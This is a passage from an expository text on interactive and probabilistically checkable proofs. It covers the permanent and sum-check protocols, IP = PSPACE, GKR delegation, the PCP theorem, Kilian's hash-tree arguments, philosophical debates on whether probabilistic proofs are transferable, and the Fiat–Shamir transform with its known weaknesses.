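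Their function was the permanent. For a table of zeros and ones in which the ones mark allowed pairs, it counts the ways to pair $N$ boys with $N$ girls. The permanent of a large table is a sum of permanents of smaller tables, so if the prover gives a false value for the large one, at least one of its values for the smaller ones must also be false, but the verifier doesn't know which. Lund and colleagues therefore combine two tables $C$ and $D$ into the line $C+x(D-C)$, along which the permanent is a polynomial of low degree in $x$. The prover states this polynomial, and the verifier checks it against the claimed values at $x=0$ and $x=1$. The verifier then picks a random $x$, which replaces the two claims with a single claim about the table at that point. Repeating these steps eventually leaves a claim about a table with a single entry, which the verifier can read.

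Earlier theorems by Leslie Valiant and Seinosuke Toda had shown that anyone who can compute permanents can answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy, so the permanent protocol gave interactive proofs for the whole hierarchy. The graph protocol needs only one question and one answer per test, and many tests can run at the same time. But the permanent protocol needs more rounds as the table grows, and if a fixed number of rounds were always enough, the hierarchy would collapse.

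The next target was PSPACE, whose hardest problems include deciding the truth of a quantified formula, such as "for all $x_1$ there are $x_2$ and $x_3$ such that the formula holds". We can turn such a statement into arithmetic by replacing "there is" with a sum over 0 and 1, and "for all" with a product over the same values. The statement is true exactly when the result is not zero. With the formula from the example, the sum over $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 2 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the whole statement has the value $2 \times 2 = 4$ and is true. The statement "there is an $x_1$ such that for all $x_2$ and $x_3$ the formula holds" has the value 0, so it is false.

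But each product can double the degree of the polynomial in the variables that come before it. After fifty products the degree could be about $10^{15}$ times higher, and the prover's messages would be too long to read. Adi Shamir announced a solution on 26 December, less than two weeks after the permanent protocol. He inserted fresh copies of the variables into the formula, so no variable passes through more than a couple of products before a new copy replaces it.

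Alexander Shen later found a simpler way. Since $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, replacing $X^2$ with $X$ leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged. For example, $2+X-X^2$ becomes the constant 2. The verifier can check each replacement with one more round of the same kind. The values can also become very large, so in Shamir's version the prover first names a prime that does not divide the final value, and both sides work modulo that prime.

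In this way every claim in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse, that every claim with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, is easier to show. For any protocol, a machine can go through the tree of possible conversations and calculate the best possible prover's chance of success. It averages over the verifier's coin tosses, takes the maximum over the prover's replies, and reuses its memory from one branch to the next. This may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. Shamir (1992) could therefore state an exact equality in *IP = PSPACE*, where IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs.

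### A game that White wins

A quantified formula can describe a game. "White can force a win" means that there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White, and so on until White has won. The variables encode the moves in binary, and the formula after the quantifiers is true if White followed the rules and either White won or Black broke them. If the number of moves is at most some fixed power of the size of the board, deciding whether White can force a win is in PSPACE. Chess on ever larger boards with no limit on the number of moves is not in PSPACE unless PSPACE is much larger than theorists believe.

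Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* retells a story by Steven Rudich about a man on a street corner who says he is God. As proof, he offers to win every game of chess in which he plays White. A bystander objects that a century of victories would prove nothing, because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Instead of playing, the crowd can ask him a short series of random questions, each depending on the last. The reason this works has "less to do with chess than with the zeroes of polynomials".

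The crowd learns that White can win, but little about how. If the prover's first polynomial is nonzero at 1, White can win after setting the first bit of the first move to 1. The next polynomial concerns a game in which that bit is, say, 83, a value it cannot have in a real move. If revealing even one bit is too much, the method of Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues converts the conversation into a zero-knowledge one, provided secure encryption exists.

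Aaronson's crowd concludes that the man *knows* a winning strategy, but the soundness calculation shows only that one exists. A commenter on Aaronson's post, Andy D, raised the related concern that the usual starting position might have a special feature that makes it easy to win from, so a proof about that position alone would not show that the man can play perfectly from any other. He suggested testing the man on random positions in a PSPACE-complete game, chosen so that success on most of them implies the ability to solve them all.

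### A prover that can do the work

No prover could do the computation this proof requires for real chess. Finding perfect play by brute force might take about $10^{60}$ steps. The formula with 300 variables has the same problem, since without a shortcut the prover must add up $2^{299}$ terms for each value it needs for its first polynomial. For a computation that uses $S$ units of memory, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) puts the prover's time in the original IP = PSPACE protocol at $2^{O(S \log S)}$.

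This overhead remains even for easy computations. A program whose memory grows only like $\log n$ finishes in polynomial time, but by the formula, its prover needs about $n^{O(\log\log n)}$ steps, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$.

This matters to anyone who hands ordinary work to a stronger machine, such as a phone user who sends a long calculation to a data centre and wants proof that the answer is right. The data centre should do only moderately more work than the calculation takes, and the phone should do much less than the calculation takes. In *Delegating Computation* (2017, first published in 2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave a protocol that achieves this for a large class of calculations. It is now usually called GKR, after their initials.

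They write the calculation as a circuit, in which gates add or multiply two numbers and pass on the result. The gates form layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom, and each gate takes its numbers from the layer below. The verifier has too little computing time to calculate the layers in between. The prover calculates them, but the verifier has no reason to believe the prover.

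For each layer $i$, counted from the top, let $V_i$ be the polynomial that gives the value of every gate when one inserts the gate's binary number. If a layer has two gates with the values 3 and 8, then $V(X) = 3+5X$. Its value at 10 is 53, a mixture of both gates, so an error in either gate would almost always change it. The layers are linked by

$$V_i(z)=\sum_{k,l}\Big[\mathrm{add}_i(z,k,l)\big(V_{i+1}(k)+V_{i+1}(l)\big)+\mathrm{mult}_i(z,k,l)\,V_{i+1}(k)\,V_{i+1}(l)\Big].$$

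The sum runs over all pairs of gates in the layer below. The wiring polynomial $\mathrm{add}_i(z,k,l)$ equals 1 when gate $z$ adds the results of gates $k$ and $l$, and 0 for other gates; $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication. Because the right-hand side is a sum over zeros and ones, the two parties can run the sum-check protocol on it:

1. The prover claims an output, which is a claim about one value of $V_0$.
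2. Sum-check reduces this to claims about two values of $V_1$, at random points.
3. The prover states how $V_1$ behaves along the line through these two points. The verifier picks a random point on the line, as in the permanent protocol, and one claim remains.
4. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, which the verifier has and can check alone.

Suppose a circuit has a billion gates in 40 layers of 25 million, and works modulo the prime $2^{61}-1$. A gate number then has 25 bits, so each layer needs 50 rounds of sum-check with polynomials of degree 2, and one restriction to a line. The prover sends about 7,000 numbers, or 55 kilobytes, and the verifier accepts a false output with probability about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. As with the formula, this holds however powerful the prover is, but only if the verifier asks its questions live. Researchers have found attacks on versions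 without interaction.

The honest prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system based on GKR and reduced this work to about $S \log S$ steps for a circuit of $S$ gates.

How much work the verifier saves depends on the number of layers. Multiplying large matrices takes few layers, because most of the work can happen at the same time. If every step of a program needs the result of the step before, there are nearly as many layers as steps, and the verifier saves little or nothing compared with running the program. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a different construction that avoids this problem for programs with polynomial memory and a running time of up to $n^{(\log n)^\delta}$, for some small constant $\delta$. Berger and colleagues raised the limit on running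 time to $n^{O(\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n})}$, the first improvement in almost ten years. Both limits exceed every fixed power of $n$, so they cover any polynomial-time program, but they are far below exponential time.

### The computation has to be written down

The verifier in the small example had to calculate $P(5,11,20)$, which it could do because it had the formula. Suppose it had only a sealed device that indicates whether a given assignment is a solution. The device would accept 0 and 1 as values, but not 5. Even all eight answers would not determine $P(5,11,20)$, because other polynomials have the same values when every variable is 0 or 1. The simplest is $(1-x_1)x_2+x_1x_3$, which gives 56 at that point instead of 94. The two parties could run the protocol on this polynomial, but the verifier would in general need all eight of the device's answers to evaluate it at $(5,11,20)$. For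 300 variables, it would again need $2^{300}$ answers. This is also why IP = PSPACE can fail once the computation may consult an oracle, a source of answers that nobody can look inside.

GKR has the same requirement in another form, since the verifier must be able to evaluate the wiring polynomials. Reading a billion gates would take too long, so the circuit needs a short rule that determines which gates are connected, as circuits for repetitive calculations usually have. Without such a rule, the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials before the input arrives, at random points that it keeps secret. This takes about as long as running the whole circuit once.

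Somebody therefore has to write the claim as an exact formula, program or circuit before the verifier asks its first question. For chess this is tedious but possible, because the rules settle every case. If the programmer forgets castling, the verifier will become just as certain, but of a claim about chess without castling.

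## A long proof checked at a few places: probabilistically checkable proofs

The protocols so far need a prover who stays to answer questions. Readers of a written proof usually can't question its author, so they have to check the text themselves. If it is very long, they may want to check a few random lines and trust the rest.

Checking a few random lines doesn't work for an ordinary proof, because one wrong line is enough to reach a false conclusion. If a proof has a million lines and one is wrong, a reader who checks 60 random lines has a 0.006 per cent chance of finding it. For an even chance, the reader has to check half a million. The colouring protocol has the same weakness, which is why it needed 2,000 rounds.

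A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is written in a format where any attempt to prove a false claim has errors in so many places that a few random checks will probably find an error.

### The PCP theorem

The verifier has two budgets, one for the coins it tosses and one for the places it reads. Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, defines $\mathrm{PCP}[r,q]$ as the class of yes-or-no questions for which a polynomial-time verifier can toss $O(r)$ coins, read $O(q)$ bits of a written proof, and meet two conditions:

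- If the answer is yes, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts.
- If the answer is no, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof contains.

The PCP theorem is the equation

$$\mathrm{NP} = \mathrm{PCP}[\log n, 1],$$

where $n$ is the length of the claim. The 1 means that the number of bits read is a constant, however long the claim and its proof are. The verifier does still read the claim itself.

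The limit on coin tosses also limits the length of the proof. With $c\log_2 n$ coins there are only $n^c$ possible sequences of tosses, and each leads to a constant number of places, so all the places the verifier might read fit into a text of polynomial length. A polynomial-time machine can try all $n^c$ sequences, so it can use the proof as an ordinary certificate, which gives the easy half of the equation.

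### A table of sums

The simplest PCP stays within the limit on reading but far exceeds the limit on coin flips. Katz (2008), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, builds it for systems of quadratic equations modulo 2, where every variable is 0 or 1 and $1+1=0$. The claim to be proved is that the equations have a common solution.

This problem is NP-complete. The condition "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)=0$, and a new variable $y$ with the equation $y=x_1x_2$ turns the cubic term into a quadratic one. (If someone could get rid of the quadratic terms as well, school algebra would solve the system and P would equal NP.)

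Suppose the prover has a solution $a_1,\dots,a_n$. There are $n^2$ products $a_ia_j$, including $a_ia_i$, which equals $a_i$. For every subset of these products, the prover writes down one bit, the subset's sum modulo 2. With two variables there are four products and 16 subsets, so the table has 16 bits.

This format spreads errors over the whole table. Any two different solutions differ on some product. We can pair up the subsets so that those in each pair differ only in whether they contain that product. The tables for the two solutions agree on exactly one subset in each pair, so changing even one variable changes exactly half the table.

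However, a cheating prover can write any bits, so the verifier needs three tests. For example, the equations $x_1x_2=1$ and $x_1+x_2=1$ have no common solution, because the first requires both variables to be 1 and the second requires exactly one of them to be 1.

To test whether the table is a table of sums at all, the verifier picks two random subsets $S$ and $T$ and forms $S+T$, the set of products in exactly one of them. In an honest table, the bits for $S$ and $T$ add up to the bit for $S+T$ modulo 2, since any product in both subsets counts twice and cancels. The verifier reads the three bits and checks this rule. A table that always obeys it is called linear.

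If a table differs from every linear table in at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its entries, it fails this test with probability at least $\varepsilon$. For each linear table $L$, let $c_L$ be the share of entries on which the two tables agree minus the share on which they disagree. A Fourier analysis calculation, also set out in *PCP based on Linearity Testing* (Hansen and Rasmussen, 2010), shows that the squares of the $c_L$ add up to 1 and that the table passes with probability exactly $\frac12+\frac12\sum_L c_L^3$. Because the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most the largest $c_L$, which is at most $1-2\varepsilon$. The table therefore passes with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$.

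A table that usually passes may still contain a few wrong bits, perhaps including the one the verifier needs next. To find the bit for a subset $S$, the verifier therefore picks a random subset $R$ and adds the bits for $R$ and $R+S$. Each of these two bits is at a uniformly random place in the table, so if at most one entry in 48 is wrong, the result is right with probability at least 23/24.

**Do the products fit together?** A linear table can still assign impossible values to the products. In the example, the prover could use $a_1=1$, $a_2=0$ and $a_1a_2=a_2a_1=1$, which satisfies both equations. To catch this, the verifier picks two random sets of variables and checks that the sum of the first set times the sum of the second equals the sum of all the products between them. This takes three entries of the table, each needing two reads, for six reads in total. In the example, 6 of the 16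 choices reveal the inconsistency. In general at least a quarter do. Wrong entries in the table can lower the chance of rejection, but not below 1/8.

**Does the solution satisfy the equations?** The verifier adds up a random selection of the equations, because checking every one would take too many reads. This gives a single equation whose left-hand side is one entry of the table. If the solution violates any of the original equations, half of the possible selections give an equation that it also violates. For example, if the prover writes an honest table for $a_1=a_2=1$, which violates only the second equation, the verifier notices whenever its selection includes that equation. This test takes two reads.

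The verifier reads 11 bits in all and rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/48. If it runs the tests 33 times, it reads 363 bits and accepts a false claim with probability below one half. The number of bits read does not depend on the number of variables.

The drawback is the length. With ten variables, the table has $2^{100}$ bits, or about $10^{30}$. With 300 variables, it has $2^{90{,}000}$ bits, and choosing one random entry takes 90,000 coin tosses.

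### Making errors more common

Dinur's proof of the PCP theorem keeps the length of the checkable proof polynomial. It begins with three-colouring. If a graph with $m$ edges can't be three-coloured, a colouring may still violate only one edge, a share of $1/m$. Dinur repeatedly transforms the graph so that this share at least doubles each time, until it reaches a constant. Each round has three steps.

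1. Add edges that impose no condition, so that the graph becomes an expander, a graph in which random walks quickly spread everywhere.
2. Replace the edges with walks of $t$ steps. For each vertex, the proof must now give a colour for every vertex within about $t/2$ steps. The verifier picks a random walk, and checks that the lists at its two ends agree and break none of the old conditions between them. A single violated edge now spoils many walks, so the share of violations grows by a factor of roughly $\sqrt t$.
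3. The lists are much longer than single colours, so replace each check of two lists with a small PCP for that check. Its size doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so even an exponentially long table is affordable here.

The first and third steps lose some of the gain, but a large enough $t$ makes up for it.

A graph with a million edges needs about 20 rounds. If each round made the graph ten times larger, the result would be $10^{20}$ times the original size, which is too large to use, though still polynomial. Dinur also starts from an earlier PCP by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan, in which any proof of a false claim already violates a $1/(\log n)^{O(1)}$ share of the conditions. About $\log\log n$ rounds are then enough, and the proof length falls to $n(\log n)^{O(1)}$, although the hidden constants are still large.

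The verifier in Dinur's short proofs can read only two symbols, but then its error is close to 1. In *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024) got the error below any chosen constant while still reading two symbols from a proof of nearly linear length. They also derived a limit on approximating 3-SAT from the now refuted exponential-time hypothesis, but the PCP doesn't depend on that hypothesis. *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (2026) gives a more elementary construction with small error.

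### Sixty bits

Håstad (2002) showed in *Some optimal inapproximability results* that reading three bits of the proof is enough for an error close to one half. The verifier adds the three bits modulo 2 and accepts if the sum equals the required value. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a PCP of this kind whose verifier accepts an honest proof with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ and any proof of a false claim with probability at most $\frac12+\varepsilon$.

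With $\varepsilon=0.001$, repeating the check 20 times means reading 60 bits. A false claim passes all 20 checks with probability at most $0.501^{20}$, or about one in a million. The reader who checked 60 lines of an ordinary proof missed the error 99.994 per cent of the time.

An honest proof passes all 20 checks about 98 per cent of the time. Håstad couldn't have raised this to 100 per cent without proving that P equals NP. Each possible check is a linear equation in the bits of the proof, so if an honest proof always passed, the equations for a true claim would have a common solution, and Gaussian elimination can quickly determine whether one exists. Checks that combine three bits in other ways can let an honest proof pass every time. For these, *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* gives $\frac34+\varepsilon$ as the best error known in the 1990s. With that error, reading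 60 bits would have left about one chance in 300 of accepting a false claim.

Here too, reading so little makes the proof long. The proof in Håstad's construction has about $n^{3u}\,2^{2^{3u}}$ bits, where $u$ is a constant that grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $u=3$, the second factor is already $2^{512}$.

Håstad was mainly interested in approximation. If each condition in a 3-SAT formula has exactly three variables, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better approximation unless P equals NP. Most theorists who use the PCP theorem use it to prove limits like this, and never write or check a PCP.

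### From two provers to one reliable computer

PCPs grew out of proofs with two provers who cannot talk to each other. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. But if the verifier puts one of those questions to a second prover, who hasn't heard the others, the two answers may differ and expose the first prover. The first prover is therefore safest if it answers as though from a fixed text. Håstad explains that to get a PCP, one writes down both provers' answers to every possible question.

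In 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved MIP = NEXP, which means that two provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any claim in NEXP, the class of claims with certificates of up to exponential length. They extended the polynomial methods behind sum-check and added a test that the provers' answers come from a polynomial of the right form. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved MIP* = RE, which means that provers who share quantum entanglement can convince the verifier of any claim in RE, a still larger class. RE includes every true claim that a given program eventually stops, although no algorithm can decide in general which programs do.

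Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, adapted the two-prover method to ordinary computations. They showed how to turn a record of $N$ steps into a proof of length about $N^{1+\varepsilon}$ that a verifier can check in $(\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ steps. With this method, they wrote, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers have untested hardware and unreliable software.

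Such a verifier doesn't have time to read the whole claim. It could accept a correct proof of a slightly different claim, so Babai and colleagues require the claim to be encoded with an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different claims differ in many places, so a few random reads can tell them apart. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Sudan and Mario Szegedy reduced the number of reads to a constant, which completed the PCP theorem. They used a method that Arora and Shmuel Safra had found for nesting one PCP inside another.

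### Fixing the proof before reading it

All these error bounds assume that the proof is complete before the verifier decides where to read. If the prover instead learns the 11 places in the table of sums first, it can pass without having a table. It answers 0 everywhere, except that in the last test it makes one of the two bits a 1 if the equation requires it. Babai and colleagues noticed the same danger in a program that computes each bit only on request. They suggested running a second copy separately and comparing some of the answers.

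The prover could also send the whole proof in advance, but a proof of $2^{40}$ bits takes up 137 gigabytes, and the verifier reads only 60 bits of it. In 1992, Joe Kilian found a way to send less data. His method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, here 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value.

1. The prover hashes the bits of the proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. The structure is called a hash tree, and the last value is its root.
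2. It sends the root to the verifier, as a commitment to the entire proof.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends them to the prover.
4. The prover sends the bits at the places these coins determine. With each bit, it includes the neighbouring value at every level of the tree.
5. The verifier recomputes the root from each bit and its neighbours. It accepts if the root is right every time and the bits pass the PCP's test.

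For $2^{40}$ bits, the tree has 40 levels, so opening one bit requires at most 1,280 bytes of neighbouring values, and opening sixty requires at most about 77 kilobytes.

In exchange, the verifier gives up protection against provers with unlimited time. There are far more proofs than roots, so many proofs share the same root. A prover with unlimited time could find two such proofs and switch between them after seeing the verifier's coins, which is why Kilian's protocol is called an argument. Theorists don't expect to avoid this limitation, since similar savings with soundness against every prover would imply that complexity classes collapse.

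In *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) show that the total error is at most the sum of the PCP's own error, the chance that a prover with somewhat more time can break the commitment, and a small allowance. Their proof recovers almost the whole PCP by repeatedly resetting the prover, as in a proof of knowledge, and these resets weaken the bound. For a proof of $2^{40}$ bits and a prover who can compute $2^{80}$ hashes, their formula adds about 2 per cent to the PCP's error, ignoring a constant factor. An analysis that treats the hash function as perfectly random needs no resets and adds only about $10^{-29}$. The difference comes from the method of proof, and no known attack achieves the larger figure.

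Silvio Micali later removed the interaction by using a hash to choose which places to check. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum say that the analysis of this idea is in the same idealised setting.

### Why mathematicians don't publish them

Babai and colleagues also considered mathematical proofs. One of their examples is the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which probably no single person had checked in full. In principle, the mathematicians who wrote it could have published a PCP that any reader could check in moments.

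But they would first have needed a complete formal proof, with every definition, axiom and rule of logic written out. Few mathematicians write such proofs because, as Aaronson explained in 2019 in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, it takes a huge amount of time "for almost no return in new insight". AI systems have since made formal proofs easier to produce, as the Lean proof that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis shows. This doesn't help the case for PCPs, because anyone who has a formal proof can usually have a computer check every line. A PCP would save some computer time, but it would be longer and leave a small chance of error.

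The exact size of the error probability may not matter much. Aaronson recalls an old joke that an error probability of $10^{-200}$ is good enough for air traffic control, but not for a mathematics journal. He adds that in practice a bad random number generator is a far greater risk. A reader of a PCP also relies on the proof that its tests work. The project *the PCP Theorem in Lean* is formalising that proof, including the exponentially long construction.

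A mathematician who read 60 bits of a PCP would also learn nothing about why the theorem is true. The information is still in the text. In the table of sums, for example, a reader can recover each variable $a_i$ by looking up the subset that contains only $a_ia_i$, using the random shift to correct errors. But this only recovers the original certificate, which the author could have published instead.

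PCPs would be more useful for proofs that take a lot of computation to check in full. Aaronson mentions Marijn Heule and colleagues' 2016 solution of the Pythagorean triples problem, which took up 200 terabytes. Even there, a few groups with large computers can check everything and tell anyone willing to trust them.

### Where short proofs are in use

Blockchain users don't want to rely on a few trusted groups, so without short proofs thousands of computers have to repeat the same calculation. In 2015, the survey *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* still described the technology as approaching "near practicality". By 2025 it was in everyday use on Ethereum. Services such as Starknet process large batches of transactions elsewhere, then post a short proof that they did so correctly. The network checks this proof instead of repeating the work. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses short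 proofs to keep payment details secret as well. In 2026, Google used a short proof for a research result about its secret quantum circuit.

Few of these systems use a classic PCP, because writing one takes too long. In systems like Starknet's, the prover commits to several shorter tables one after another, with new random questions in between. They still rely on the hash tree and on the assumption that the prover can't break it.

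## A transcript that convinces nobody else, and the Fiat–Shamir transform

A verifier who has finished the sum-check protocol can't convince a colleague just by handing over the transcript, which contains the claimed total, the prover's polynomials and the random numbers. The colleague can repeat every calculation in it, but the calculations were only convincing because the prover had to send each polynomial before it knew the next random number, and the colleague didn't see that happen.

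Suppose the prover wants to claim that the small formula has five solutions instead of four, and knows that the first random number will be 3. The honest polynomial, $2+X-X^2$, has the value $-4$ there, which is 97 modulo 101. The prover sends $43+21X-X^2$ instead. This supports the total of 5 and also has the value 97 at 3, so from then on the prover can answer truthfully. If the other two numbers are 11 and 20, the transcript looks like this:

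| Round | Claimed sum | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $43+21X-X^2$ | 43 and 63 | 3 | 97 |
| 2 | 97 | $98+2X$ | 98 and 100 | 11 | 19 |
| 3 | 19 | $38+44X$ | 38 and 82 | 20 | 9 |

Every check passes, including the last one, since $P(3,11,20)$ is 9. The prover needed to know only one of the three numbers in advance. Nobody can detect the fraud from the numbers either, because 3, 11 and 20 are as likely as any other three.

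The verifier may have told the prover the number or used a predictable random number generator. Or there may have been no conversation, and one person wrote the whole transcript. If the colleague thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the verifier and the prover are working together, a false count could come with a perfect transcript about 1 per cent of the time, however large the prime.

Zero-knowledge transcripts are even weaker evidence, because anyone can use the simulator to write one, including for a graph that has no three-colouring. This can be an advantage, for example when a customer proves their identity to a bank but doesn't want the bank to be able to prove to others that the customer was there.

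### Whether a proof has to convince strangers

Philosophers disagree about whether mathematicians have a good reason to reject evidence of this kind. Their usual example is Gary Miller and Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which looks for *witnesses*, numbers smaller than $n$ for which a quick calculation shows that $n$ is not prime. To test 91, one raises a smaller number to the 45th power and divides the result by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. The remainder for 2 is 57, so 2 is a witness and 91 is not prime.

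A prime has no witnesses. If $n$ is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below $n$ are witnesses, so the chance that 30 of them picked at random include no witness is at most $4^{-30}$, or about one in $10^{18}$.

Mathematicians don't accept this as a proof that $n$ is prime, but they do accept trial division, dividing $n$ by every number up to $\sqrt n$. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, argues that reliability can't be the reason. Trial division of a 40-digit number can take $10^{20}$ divisions, and people and computers make mistakes. If the number is a product of two large primes, only one of those divisions leaves no remainder, and a mistake there is enough to make the number look prime. Rabin's test takes far fewer calculations, and mistakes would have to hide nearly every witness to make the number look prime.

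Fallis also argues that mathematicians value understanding but don't require it of a proof, since they accept trial division, which explains no more than Rabin's test. Another possible reason for rejecting probabilistic proofs is that mathematicians can recheck a written proof and find the error. But Fallis cites two groups of topologists who proved contradictory results, and careful checking found no mistake in either proof. None of the aims Fallis examines gives a satisfactory reason for rejecting probabilistic proofs.

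Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof *transferable* if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without taking anyone's word. Someone who has run Rabin's test can publish the numbers they tried, but readers can't tell how the author chose them. For example, 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17 all fail to show that 91 is composite. Five random numbers would all fail only about once in 3,000 attempts, but an author who wants 91 to look prime can choose these five deliberately.

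The author could instead take the numbers from a fixed public list, such as the digits of $\pi$. Easwaran points out that the author may still be able to choose $n$. If a theorem only requires some member of a large set to be prime, the author can search the set for a composite number that has no witnesses on the list.

Easwaran thinks transferability benefits the community more than the individual. The person who chose the numbers at random has no reason to doubt the result, but others can keep checking old results only if all the evidence is public. Easwaran leaves open whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Laboratory experiments aren't transferable either, and scientists settle for being able to repeat them.

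Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't need the numbers the author tried, which are a matter of history. The mathematical content is the claim and a method for testing it, and readers can run the test with their own random numbers. Ordinary proofs also leave some work to the reader. A paper may state without comment that $3/10 < 4/13$, and some readers will check this by cross-multiplying, others by comparing decimals.

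Jackson's reply works for prime numbers because anyone can run the test. It also works for a PCP, since each reader can choose which places in the published text to check. But a reader who wants to repeat sum-check with new random numbers needs the prover to respond to them. If the prover is no longer available, the reader has only the first verifier's word.

In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, D'Alessandro objects that mathematicians don't require transferability, because they often accept proofs with serious mistakes. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Other mathematicians corrected them using his methods, and he still got the credit. D'Alessandro therefore proposes a weaker requirement, *corrigibility*, which means that the proof must be right in outline and experts must be able to repair it without developing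 significant new mathematics.

D'Alessandro keeps the part of Easwaran's idea that rules out probabilistic proofs, which is that a competent reader must be able, in principle, to check each step. Transcripts don't meet this requirement either, because nobody can check from the page that the numbers were random. If they weren't, the transcript can't be repaired, and someone has to question the prover again.

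### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to make a prover's answers convincing to people who weren't there. They wanted to turn identification schemes into digital signatures, but their method applies to any protocol in which the verifier's only messages are public random numbers. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces those numbers with the output of a hash function. For the sum-check example, it works like this:

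1. The prover writes down the formula, the claimed total and its first polynomial.
2. It hashes all of this and converts the result into a number from 0 to 100, which serves as the first random number.
3. It adds its second polynomial, hashes the whole transcript so far and gets the second number. It does the same for the third.
4. It publishes the transcript.
5. A reader recomputes the hashes and then makes the verifier's usual checks.

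The forged transcript in the table would now almost certainly fail, because its first random number, 3, would have to equal the hash of a text that includes the polynomial $43+21X-X^2$. If the prover changes the polynomial to suit the actual hash, the hash changes again.

The transcript is now transferable, so anyone can check it at any time, no matter who wrote it. A zero-knowledge proof still reveals nothing about the colouring, but it now gives readers a record that convinces other people and that they couldn't have written themselves. The two-graph protocol can't use the transform because its coin must stay secret from the prover, who could compute it from the hash.

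### The random oracle model and private retries

All this assumes that the prover can't control or predict the hash in any useful way. The *random oracle model* makes this assumption precise by treating the hash function as an oracle that answers each new input with a fresh, uniformly random value and gives the same answer if the input is repeated. The only way to learn an answer is to query the oracle. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the transform secure in this model. Real hash functions are short public programs, so they can only resemble a random oracle.

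Even a perfect random oracle protects less well than a live verifier, because the prover can discard failed attempts without anyone seeing them. In the example modulo 101, about 5,000 false polynomials support the total of 5 and agree with the honest one at two points. The prover can hash these polynomials one after another until a hash lands on one of that polynomial's two points. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2/101, so the prover needs about fifty attempts on average. A live verifier would accept the false total at most 4 per cent of the time, but the reader of the transcript has almost no protection.

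A larger field solves this problem. Suppose the prover can make $2^{60}$ attempts, which would take a thousand machines, each computing ten billion hashes per second, about 32 hours. In a field of size $2^{128}$, an attempt with a polynomial of degree 2 succeeds with probability at most $2^{-127}$, so the chance that any of the $2^{60}$ attempts succeeds is at most $2^{-67}$, or about seven in $10^{21}$. But the prime $2^{61}-1$, which was ample for a live verifier in the GKR example, would be too small, since at least one of the $2^{60}$ attempts would probably succeed.

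This is the same problem that Easwaran saw in the public list. The prover can't choose the random numbers, but it can search for a text that suits them. The transform allows this search, so designers make the chance per attempt so small that no feasible search is likely to succeed. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for verifying the reward models that score language models' answers, states that a prover who makes $Q$ hash queries gains at most $Q/2^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the length of the hash in bits. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), the bound also depends on the number of rounds.

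The Fiat–Shamir transform can make a protocol with many rounds insecure. In the colouring protocol with 100 edges, a cheating prover can survive any one round with probability 0.99, but rarely survives all 2,000. Suppose a hash, rather than the verifier, picks the edge after each round's commitments. Whenever the hash picks a bad edge, the prover can redo that round with new commitments and keep all the earlier rounds. The prover then needs only about 2,020 attempts to get through all 2,000 rounds.

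The prover should therefore commit to every round first, so that one hash picks all the edges at once. A cheat then needs about 500 million attempts, which is still easy for a computer. It takes about 8,800 rounds to bring the chance of success per attempt down to $2^{-128}$. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, lists this loss over many rounds as one of five kinds of design error. Sum-check over a large field avoids it, because a cheat is already very unlikely to succeed in any single round.

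### What goes into the hash

In the *weak* Fiat–Shamir transform, the hash covers the prover's messages but not the whole claim, so the prover can choose part of the claim after learning the random numbers.

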